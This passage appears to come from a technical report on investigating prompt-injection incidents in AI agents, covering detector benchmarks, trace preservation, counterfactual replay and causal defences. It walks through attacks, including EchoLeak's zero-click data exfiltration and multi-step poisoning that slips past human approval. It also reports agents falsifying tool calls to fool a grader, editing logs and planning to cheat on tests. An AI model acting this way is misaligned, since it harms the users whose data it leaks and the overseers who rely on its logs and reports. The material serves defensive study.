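Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such detectors on the kind of text that agents receive. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines, both come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a model and recorded the results, which were harmless by construction. Liu then planted published attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and counted any result that differed from its clean version as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. The table gives the share of injections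 that five of the detectors caught with each threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. The last column gives their false alarms at the default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | False alarms on AgentDojo, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
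| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |

PIGuard's result on BIPIA is explained by its training data, which included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not the attacks in Liu's test. The Horizon-Labs detector's training data included structured tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no text in it from any of the three test sets. Familiarity with an attack's wording did not help by itself, since on τ-bench PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack it had seen in training, as a short prompt, and 55.8% of those whose attack was new to it.

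False alarms keep the user's task from being finished. In one AgentDojo run, a tool returned the message "Password updated." and PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, gave it a score of 1.00. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks when nothing malicious had happened.

The leading detectors have known gaps. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task, and no other detector caught more than 39%. Most of the detectors also cut off text beyond a limit of between 512 and 2,048 tokens, so small print at the end of a long contract might never reach the classifier. Liu used only fixed, published attacks and describes the detection rates as upper bounds, since an attacker who knows the detector can write injections that evade it. A forged invoice whose only deceptive content is a false account number contains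 no instruction to detect.

Liu also tried a method closer to checking the fit with the task. Liu gave two small general-purpose models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The models caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the two agent simulations at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did. Liu tried only one wording of the question. The models still examined incoming text, so these results are weak evidence of how well a monitor of outgoing tool calls would do.

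### Why most alerts are false

An alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but injections are rare, and that changes what an alert means. Suppose that one document in 10,000 carries an injection, and that a detector catches 95% of the injected documents and flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of a million documents:

- 100 carry an injection, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.
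- The detector therefore raises 10,094 alerts, of which 95, or 0.94%, are real.

If *p* is the share of documents with an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The detector in the example has almost exactly PIGuard's score on BIPIA, so more than 99 in 100 alerts can be false even when a detector's benchmark score looks excellent. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Liu's tests are too small to establish a rate that low. The Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of 339 clean AgentDojo results, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. It flagged 0.7% of the clean results from τ-bench.

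Whether the false alarms matter depends on volume. A company that receives 200 documents a day would get about two false alarms a day and one injection every 50 days. A clerk could handle that if they read the hundredth alert as carefully as the first. A coding agent that reads hundreds of tool results per request would trigger several false alarms each time, and its owner would soon switch the detector off.

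When errors are rare, a smaller share of the alerts from content checks is correct, too. In Badalova and Mayr's test of RefChecker, nearly a third of the references were bad, and 47% of the tool's alerts were correct. With the same error rates, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct if one reference in a hundred were bad.

### Injection attempts in the wild

The figure of one in 10,000 is hypothetical. The best measured rate comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other text that only discusses the attack, which left 9,676 pages on 285 sites, or about one page in 124,000. The true number is higher, because the search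 missed disguised, unusual and non-English wording.

Few of these injections looked like attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues added injections found through two other search services, for a total of 15,387. More than half contained instructions for an AI system to produce junk, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. Thirteen were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

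Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, first by pattern matching, then with Gemini and finally by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless text about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to promote a business and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give a figure for how common it was.

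If one page in 124,000 carried an injection, the detector in the worked example would raise about 1,300 alerts for every real one. That ratio may be roughly right for an agent that browses the open web, but it is probably too pessimistic for the invoice agent, because an archive of public pages contains no private email, and a criminal has a better reason to write to an agent that pays bills than to plant text on a random page. Neither study gives a rate for company inboxes, but if one invoice in 100 carried an injection, about half the alerts would be real.

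An injected instruction does not always hijack the model that reads it. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages in four formats. The smallest models obeyed the injection in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of runs across all formats. An agent with tools might behave differently. In six runs the model warned about the injection and then obeyed it, so an investigator who finds such a warning in an agent's report should still check what the agent did next.

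### Months without a complaint

Wrong content can go unnoticed because it looks correct. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes how GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found 100 invented citations, and each had got past three to five expert referees. Some closely resembled real citations. *CheckIfExist* (2026) mentions references in which an author's initials had been replaced with guessed first names.

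Published errors can last for years. Badalova and Mayr summarize an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. A fabricated reference from 2023 could have remained in the literature for more than two years before the audit counted it. The auditors could not establish that a language model had produced every fabricated reference, since some may have come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

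A misread total on an invoice would normally be caught sooner, because the company closes its books every month or year. A wrong sentence in a market report written by the agent might never go through a check like that.

Hijacking stays hidden for a different reason, which is that the user often gets what they asked for. The invoice agent still pays the bill after forwarding the mailbox, so neither the clerk nor the supplier has reason to complain. The people whose emails leaked do not know about it.

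Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor, for example because they were in a page's code or in tiny or colourless type. Of the 8,620 affected pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

Software can misuse an agent just as quietly without planting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the firm Manifold Security that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email. This happened silently if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. Because the trigger was a forged click rather than ingested content, the attack falls outside control hijacking as defined here, and a detector that scans text for instructions would have had nothing to examine.

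### Influence that builds up over a session

Most of these checks examine one item at a time, so they can miss an attack spread over several. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the invoice agent on Monday to say that the supplier is changing banks. On Wednesday the fraudster sends the new account number "for your records", and the agent saves it. On Friday the real supplier sends an invoice, and the agent pays it into the saved account. Neither fraudulent email contains an instruction to pay, and saving a supplier's details and paying a genuine invoice are both part of the agent's job.

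Microsoft's testers found this kind of gradual contamination highly effective and difficult to detect. They also got past human approval by escalating in small steps, none of which clearly needed a review. Detection requires analysing behaviour across the full session, which most of the systems they tested did not do.

Ordinary errors build up in a similar way. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four sizes of the Qwen3 model. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the one that began the sequence, and were almost four times as common. The model became more consistent because it was building on its own mistake. If the invoice agent records a payment of 14,000 and then writes a cash forecast, the forecast will follow from the wrong figure, and asking for it again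 will produce much the same forecast.

Comparing the end of a series of steps with its beginning helps with both problems. The bookkeeper could check the forecast against the original invoices instead of the agent's own records. A monthly list of every supplier account number that had changed, and the message that prompted each change, would expose the fraudster's two emails even though each looked harmless when it arrived.

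## Preserving the record of the agent's run

Once the bookkeeper has noticed the payment of 14,000, someone has to find out what the agent read before making it. The evidence is in the trace, the stored record of the run's prompts, ingested content, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Parts of it may soon be deleted. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours.

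The investigator needs the text exactly as the model received it, because the invoice itself may differ. The page may show 1,400 although the document reader returned 14,000. It may contain a line in white type that a person cannot see but the reader passes on, or small print that the reader skips and that therefore cannot have influenced the agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that nobody can faithfully recover later what the system failed to record during the run, and that a more detailed trace does not necessarily contain the evidence for a particular question.

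### What each record can reveal

Ezell and colleagues based their framework, which covers system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. Analysts in those fields work back from the final mistake to the conditions that allowed it. The system factors include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software around the model).

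In this scheme, an agent that overlooks a decimal point makes a cognitive error of observation, while one that follows a planted instruction makes an error of decision-making, because it prioritises the wrong goal. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws visible in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as people do.

They also list which records can reveal which factors. The table gives most of their entries and shows how each could be used in the invoice case.

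| Record | Factors it can reveal | Use in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Whether the developer told the agent to treat documents only as information |
| User's prompt | Contextual | Whether the task covered sending mail |
| Ingested content | Contextual | What total the document reader returned, and whether it passed on the planted line |
| Scaffolding logs | System | Whether a filter examined the invoice |
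| Reasoning text | All three | What the agent wrote about the total or the planted line |
| Replies and tool calls | All three | The amount and payee in the payment call, and any call to forward mail |
| Timestamps and identifiers | All three | Whether the forwarding came after the invoice |
| Model version and settings | All three | Which model to use when repeating the run |
| Tool permissions, state and stored data | Contextual | Which accounts the agent could reach, and what they held |

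To trace the overpayment, the investigator first compares the reader's result with the payment call. If the reader returned 14,000, the investigator then checks that figure against the page, since an attacker could have hidden it in the file. If the reader returned 1,400 but the call contained 14,000, the figure changed after the reader returned it, and the investigator should search the rest of the context for 14,000 before blaming the model.

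It is harder to establish why the agent forwarded the mailbox. Finding the planted line in the content the agent ingested proves only that the agent was exposed to it. If the agent made a call to forward mail right after ingesting the line, the two are probably connected, but confirming this takes a test such as counterfactual replay, where investigators re-run the agent with the line removed.

Ezell and colleagues' table has no separate entry for the agent's own memory, although what an agent saves in one run can cause an error in a later one. Suppose a fraudster's email led the agent to save a false account number on Wednesday, and the agent used it for a payment on Friday. The trace of Friday's run may contain the number but not the email. Dated copies of the memory would show the investigator that the number was saved on Wednesday.

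### What one agent leaves on disk

To find out which records survive, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and copied the disk after each. The differences between successive copies showed which files each action had changed.

The most useful files were the session transcripts, in which OpenClaw links every tool call and its arguments to the result. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so an investigator may still be able to read it. Configuration backups show earlier permissions and models. The agent keeps its memory in ordinary text files.

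OpenClaw does not store the exact context the model received. An investigator has to reconstruct it from the transcript, memory files and settings, some of which may have changed since the incident. In long sessions, the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary. For example, a planted line could appear in the transcript on Monday, but by Friday the model would have only a summary of it.

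Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each action to its origin and placing it on a scale: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is inconclusive. This would help identify unprompted harmful actions. But the scale has no category for actions triggered by content the agent ingested, so anyone using it for the forwarded mailbox would have to add one.

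### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give the timeline. Researchers at the firm Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. The attack went like this:

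1. An outsider emailed an employee, with instructions worded as if for a human reader.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider.

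*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the researchers' own account, explains that the email never mentioned AI, which helped it get past Microsoft's injection classifier. The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

A log of tool calls alone might have looked normal, because Copilot searched the company's files as it does for other questions and then wrote an answer. The browser sent the data. The evidence would have been in the text of the answer and the list of documents Copilot used to write it.

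Public sources show that the EchoLeak attack worked in the researchers' tests. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, classes the flaw as an injection weakness and lists its exploitation status as "none". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. If so, EchoLeak was a hazard in the OECD's sense, but outsiders cannot examine all the records behind Microsoft's statement.

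Why Copilot complied is less certain. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public reports and found only a partial explanation under each heading. The scaffolding failed to block the incoming email or the outgoing data, but its design is not public. The email was a contextual factor, but the reports give little indication of which other emails would have worked. The cognitive error may have been failing to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or identifying them as malicious and obeying anyway. Labelling outside text more clearly might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

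To decide between the possible explanations, Ezell and colleagues would need the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. They also ask for the change logs of Microsoft's defences, because outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was adequate without them. Even the Aim researchers did not know how Copilot's search selected emails.

Customers have some logs of their own. Microsoft's Copilot audit records list the files that Copilot accessed and include a flag for detected prompt injection. An attack that gets past the prompt-injection classifier, as EchoLeak did, would presumably not set the flag. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit log identifies the conversation but doesn't include its text, which an investigator has to get from another system.

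The audit log has also been wrong. In July 2025 a user found that Copilot could read a file without logging it, according to the user's account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it was enough to produce an empty entry, and that Microsoft fixed the fault without informing customers. An empty entry from before the fix therefore does not prove that Copilot didn't read a file.

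Sometimes another company has the relevant log. ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a service that reads sources and writes reports. The request carrying the stolen data came from the service's computers, so the leak might not appear in the user's browser history or the employer's device logs.

### Tracing planted content to its entry point

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) begins with a case that could be either kind of error. GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports, produced one containing false information. The analyst considered three explanations: the model had hallucinated, someone had manipulated the web pages it read, or someone had poisoned the document collection it searched. The log contained the question, the research plan, the page addresses and a list of requests to the model. Cai and colleagues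 write that this was enough to rule out hallucination and manipulated pages. It is not obvious how, since entries of that kind do not include the text the model received.

The analyst then had to find where in the code the poisoned document came in, so that the program's owner could identify and remove the file. The code contained 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside data, and the analyst could rule out only 377 of them from the log. Checking the rest by hand would have taken hours.

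Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, to shorten this search. It maps how data can flow between a program's variables and groups the program's functions by what they do for the agent, such as recalling stored information or assembling a prompt. An analyst can ask whether data from one group can reach another and then follow only the matching paths. If the log has no entry for the call at the start of the path, the analyst can tell the developers where to add one.

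Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attacks against five open-source programs. The analyst found the correct entry point every time, using two queries in five cases and four in the others. The first queries cut the map to between 6% and 36% of its full size. Two established code-analysis tools, Joern and CodeQL, failed to trace the path in any of the eight cases, even when they were given its start and end. A third, Pysa, found part of the path in one case.

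All eight cases were attacks, so the tests do not show whether Origin helps recognize an ordinary mistake. Origin is also meant for programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues leave agents that choose their own next step, like the invoice agent, to future research. With those agents, investigators generally cannot tell from the code alone which tool brought in the text, so a detailed trace matters more.

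### Correct answers without evidence

Investigators may want a language model to read a long trace for them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested two models on this task using 64 saved actions from AgentDojo's simulated bank. The researchers had asked the agents to list, before each call, the inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3".

In one case an agent read a bill, paid the account number on it and cited in-3. The models acting as investigators had to find the earlier records that contained the account number, and then determine which of those the agent had cited. The second question requires a table that matches labels to records. If *H* is the set of earlier records containing the value, *B* the set of labels the agent cited and *m* the matching table, the answer is

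*H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}.

In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could establish the answer without *m*, and the right response was to say so. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of them and was right in 22, while GPT-5.6 Luna named one in 21 and was right in 12. Sonnet had found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, so it had read the log accurately and guessed the missing link. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna did in 21.

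Yun and colleagues could separate Sonnet's 22 good guesses from its 4 bad ones because they had the full record. An investigator who lacks the table cannot do that, and asking a second model may not help, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct answer without evidence for it. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels made no mistakes and gave no answer whenever it needed a table that was missing, so it is a better tool than a language model for questions this mechanical.

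The error rates may not carry over to other settings, because both models ran with reasoning turned off and the cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. The researchers also removed the table deliberately and did not measure how often real logs lack one. It is still sound practice to keep the links between records as well as the records, and to write "not established" when a link is missing, however likely the answer seems.

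### The agent's own explanation

The table shows an investigator only which record the agent cited, and the citation may omit the real cause. In a separate set of 54 runs with planted text, Yun and colleagues recorded four unauthorized actions, all by one model on one bill-paying task. Each time, the agent's list of inputs for the first such action omitted the planted document, although the agent had cited it earlier in two of the runs.

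Reasoning text can be more informative. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote out its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. They also caution that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced an action, and that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Many commercial models also expose less of their reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of Claude and Gemini return only summaries, so OpenClaw cannot store the original reasoning.

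If the invoice agent wrote in its reasoning text that the document included a request to forward the mailbox, and then forwarded it, the investigator has a strong lead. If it wrote only about paying the bill, the planted line may still have been the cause. Asking the agent to explain afterwards adds little, because the model may produce a plausible story from the same context, including the planted text. That text may contain instructions about what to leave out, as the EchoLeak email did.

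### Keeping the trace out of the agent's reach

An agent may also be able to falsify its trace. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tried to fool an automated grader by disguising some tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. The falsified calls they found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification.

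Some agents tried to edit log files in their own workspace, but the authoritative copy was kept elsewhere. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave a time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

A company can avoid some of these problems by recording the time of every call and writing the trace to storage that the agent's credentials cannot alter. It can also compare the trace with records that other parties keep, such as the bank's list of payment orders. Gruber and Hilgert recommend a similar check within OpenClaw, where a tool call that is in the runtime log but not in the transcript may indicate tampering. That check is possible only for 24 hours, after which the log disappears.

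### Retention and privacy

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. In 2025, Anthropic kept this data for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they normally stored nothing. If the forwarded mailbox was discovered after six weeks, the 30-day copy would be gone. A customer with a zero-retention agreement could not get a copy from the provider even a day later.

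Companies have good reasons to delete traces quickly. The invoice agent's trace contains employees' correspondence and suppliers' bank details, and a complete archive gives thieves another place to steal them from. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping or sharing logs, and that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents. They propose a default retention period that developers can extend for an investigation, and longer storage where agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases. Incident reports could then include redacted logs. They also suggest limiting who qualifies for zero retention, which would reduce privacy for some customers who have done nothing wrong.

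A zero-retention agreement restricts what the provider stores, but a company that runs its own agent software can usually still keep a trace, because that software assembles every prompt and receives every reply. The company could encrypt the trace, give only a few people access and delete it once the year's accounts are closed. A customer of a hosted product such as Copilot has less choice, because the vendor runs the software. In either case, when someone reports a suspicious payment or email, the company should suspend automatic deletion and ask its providers to do the same before anyone restarts or updates the agent.

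## Testing whether ingested content caused the action

A complete trace can show that the invoice agent read the planted line and then forwarded the mailbox, but not that it would have left the mailbox alone without the line. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a person or language model who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. They call for counterfactual replay from a saved point in the run, with one input removed or changed. Few researchers do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures for studies that restored a working state from the middle of a run and continued the same agent from there. One coder found one such paper, and the other found three.

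### Replaying one moment

For the forwarded mailbox, the procedure is as follows:

1. Restore the agent to its state just after it read the invoice and before its next call. Connect it to simulated tools, so that no replay sends mail or moves money.
2. Replay from that point 20 times or more with the invoice intact.
3. Replay as often with the invoice removed.
4. Replay as often with the invoice's facts kept but its instructions neutralised. For example, an order to forward the mailbox might become a statement that the document mentions forwarding mail.
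5. Compare how often the agent forwards the mailbox in each condition.

The replays with the invoice intact show whether the method works. If the agent never forwards the mailbox in them, either the replay fails to reproduce the incident or the action was rare, and the other two conditions can show little about whether the invoice caused it.

The neutralised version is needed because removing the invoice leaves the agent with no bill to pay, so it may stop before it has any chance to forward mail. The neutralised invoice still gives it a bill to pay.

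Suppose the replays give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Invoice | Runs in which the agent forwarded the mailbox | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| Instructions neutralised | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard way to express how uncertain a proportion from a small sample is. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses them for the same purpose. If the action occurs in a share *p* of *n* runs, the interval is

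(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Twenty runs without a forwarded mailbox do not prove that the agent never does this on its own. If it did so in 10% of runs, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no forwardings in 20 runs. But the gap between the conditions is large. Even at the least favourable ends of the first two intervals, 64% with the invoice and 16% without, at least (64 − 16)/64, or three quarters, of the forwardings that occur with this invoice would not have occurred without it. The result for the neutralised version suggests that the instruction, and not merely the presence of a bill, caused the forwarding. The investigator should read the one run in which the agent forwarded the mailbox anyway, because the rewriting may have left part of the instruction in place.

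If the invoice did not cause the action, the error should occur about as often when the invoice is removed or its instructions are neutralised. Suppose the agent that sent the company's correspondence to an outside bookkeeping service does so again in 16 of 20 replays with the invoice intact, 15 of 20 with it removed and 17 of 20 with its instructions neutralised. The investigator can then stop suspecting this invoice. An older email in the context could still be responsible, so the investigator has to test the other ingested content in the same way before calling the action unprompted.

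Removing a document also shortens the context, which can itself change a model's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list a placebo, inert text of the same length, among the useful manipulations. For the invoice agent, the placebo could be an ordinary bill from another supplier.

### What can spoil a replay

A saved state may look complete but still lack information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from an agent test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each using a fixed rule instead of a model. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots matched the originals byte for byte, but they left out the position in the random number stream that determined which calls would fail. Five restored copies always agreed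 with one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. Once the researchers saved the position too, every copy matched the original.

An investigator should therefore first replay the unaltered run and report how often it matches the trace. Shah's tool reports this as an action-match rate. Exact matches are often impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. Its choices can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice, because the arithmetic depends on which other requests the server is handling. Shah found that runs replayed exactly on a local model that served one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

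The result of a replay also depends on what counts as a match. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, had three models remake saved decisions and then replayed the rest of each original run unchanged. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task usually still succeeded even though the new action usually failed to have the original effect. In 22 of those 23, the model had called the intended tool. A replay could therefore miss a changed payee if it checks only the tool's name or only whether the bill was paid.

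The provider may also have replaced the model since the incident, which could change the result of a replay. In replay experiments in *The Replay Gap* (2026), switching to a stronger model early in a run changed the next action in 74% of cases, compared with 35% in control runs that kept the same model. For switches to a weaker model, the figures were 77% and 6%. An update to one model would probably change less than a switch to a different one, but a replay on the new version is still evidence about the new version. If the old version is no longer available, the incident report should mention the substitution.

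Finally, the ingested content may already have changed something outside the prompt. If the planted line led the agent to save a forwarding rule in its memory, removing only the line may make it look harmless, because the agent can still follow the rule. The investigator has to remove the rule as well, or restore a state from before the agent read the invoice.

### Testing each tool call as it happens

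Three recent defences against prompt injection run a quick version of this comparison before a tool call takes effect. Investigators can apply the same methods to a saved run, where they have time for more replays.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, define the control effect of ingested content on a proposed call *c* as

*CE*(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*).

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after everything it has read, and *p*₀(*c*) is what that probability would be if the content could supply facts but could not otherwise steer the agent. A large value means that the content drove the call. Closed models do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison in four steps:

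1. It holds back the proposed call.
2. It has a second model rewrite the tool results. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and commands become reports of what the text states. A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary.
3. It gives the agent the same task and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results, and asks for the next call again.
4. It allows the original call if the agent proposes it again with the same arguments. If the agent proposes the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the tool does not reappear, AttriGuard blocks the call.

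Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the two runs from diverging for unrelated reasons. The agent otherwise keeps working from the original text, because rewriting loses detail. In a test by He and colleagues, an agent that worked only from rewritten text completed 62% of ordinary tasks instead of 71%.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence by deleting one part of the context at a time. For a proposed action *Y* and a context *C*, the influence of a part *X* is

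Δ(*X*) = [log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)] / |*Y*|,

where |*Y*| is the length of the action in tokens. CausalArmor checks only consequential actions, such as sending or writing something. It compares the user's request, *U*, with each tool result, *S*, and flags the result if Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ. At the default setting, τ = 0, it flags any result with more influence than the request.

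Suppose the probability of the forwarding call is 0.8 with the full context, 0.7 without the clerk's request and 0.001 without the invoice. Before division by length, the request's influence is log(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, and the invoice's is log(0.8/0.001), or 6.7. CausalArmor therefore flags the invoice. It then has a model clean the invoice, blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and lets the agent choose again.

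A smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes these probabilities in place of the closed model that runs the agent. Kim and colleagues supported this substitution by showing that the defence still stopped most attacks when it used various small models. That is good enough for a filter, but it gives an investigator only indirect evidence of what caused the original model's action.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, vary both the request and the content each time a tool returns something. In half of the replays, a probe replaces the user's request. The probe asks whether the content tries to govern the agent, which passages do so, and what action they call for. AgentSentry then deletes those passages to make a cleaned version, which gives four conditions:

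| | Content as received | Content cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | A | B |
| Probe | C | D |

In each condition, AgentSentry measures the share of replays that produce a given action. Let *a* be the action the agent is about to take and *m* the action that the probe uncovers. The two main scores are

*L* = *p*A(*a*) − *p*B(*a*) and *M* = *p*C(*m*) − *p*D(*m*).

*L* is positive if cleaning the content makes the agent drop its own plan. *M* is positive if cleaning also removes the action that the probe uncovered. AgentSentry raises an alarm when both are positive.

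It has two more triggers to detect influence that builds up slowly. The first compares the agent's next action with actions the probe uncovered earlier. The second tracks *M* and a third score, *U* = *p*A(*a*) − *p*C(*a*), over three consecutive tool results. This second trigger raises an alarm if the average of the fall in *U* and the rise in *M* per step is at least 0.25 and *M* was positive at least once in that window. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so each share was either 0 or 1.

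In one of their runs, the user wanted a lunch event in the calendar. The description of an existing event contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the sent message. The probe uncovered this plan at the first tool result, so *M* was 1. *L* stayed at 0 for two steps, while the agent looked up a contact and created the event. It rose to 1 at the third step, when the agent first proposed reading the email. The agent was exposed to the instruction before it proposed any action that depended on it, so an investigator who tested only the first two steps would have found no effect on what the agent did.

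### How well the three methods perform

Zhang and colleagues tested all three systems on AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack and three agent models. The table shows the range across the models. A false alarm here is an intervention in a task with no attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | False alarms | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% to 39% | none | 40% to 58% |
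| CausalArmor | 12% to 13% | 45% to 66% | 48% to 56% |
| AttriGuard | 2% to 7% | 21% to 26% | 68% to 75% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2% to 5% | 72% to 82% |

AttriGuard and CausalArmor did much better in their own developers' tests. He and colleagues recorded no successful attacks against AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four kinds of attack. Kim and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 0.29% for CausalArmor. The teams used different models, attack wordings and tasks, and He and colleagues excluded cases in which the user had left a decision to the content. Since each team's system did well in that team's own tests, AgentSentry's attack success rate of zero also needs testing by someone else. AgentSentry's developers recorded no successes in 949 attacks per model, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.39% on similar attacks.

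Some harder attacks still get past these defences. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker had full knowledge of AttriGuard and up to 200 tries at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3, compared with 25% to 82% against other defences. All the successful attacks made the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had replaced the command with a mention that more information was available there, so the visit looked like a sensible part of the task. AgentSentry failed to stop 11 of 96 attacks in longer tasks, where the attacker had delayed the trigger, planted text in the agent's memory or spread the attack over several documents.

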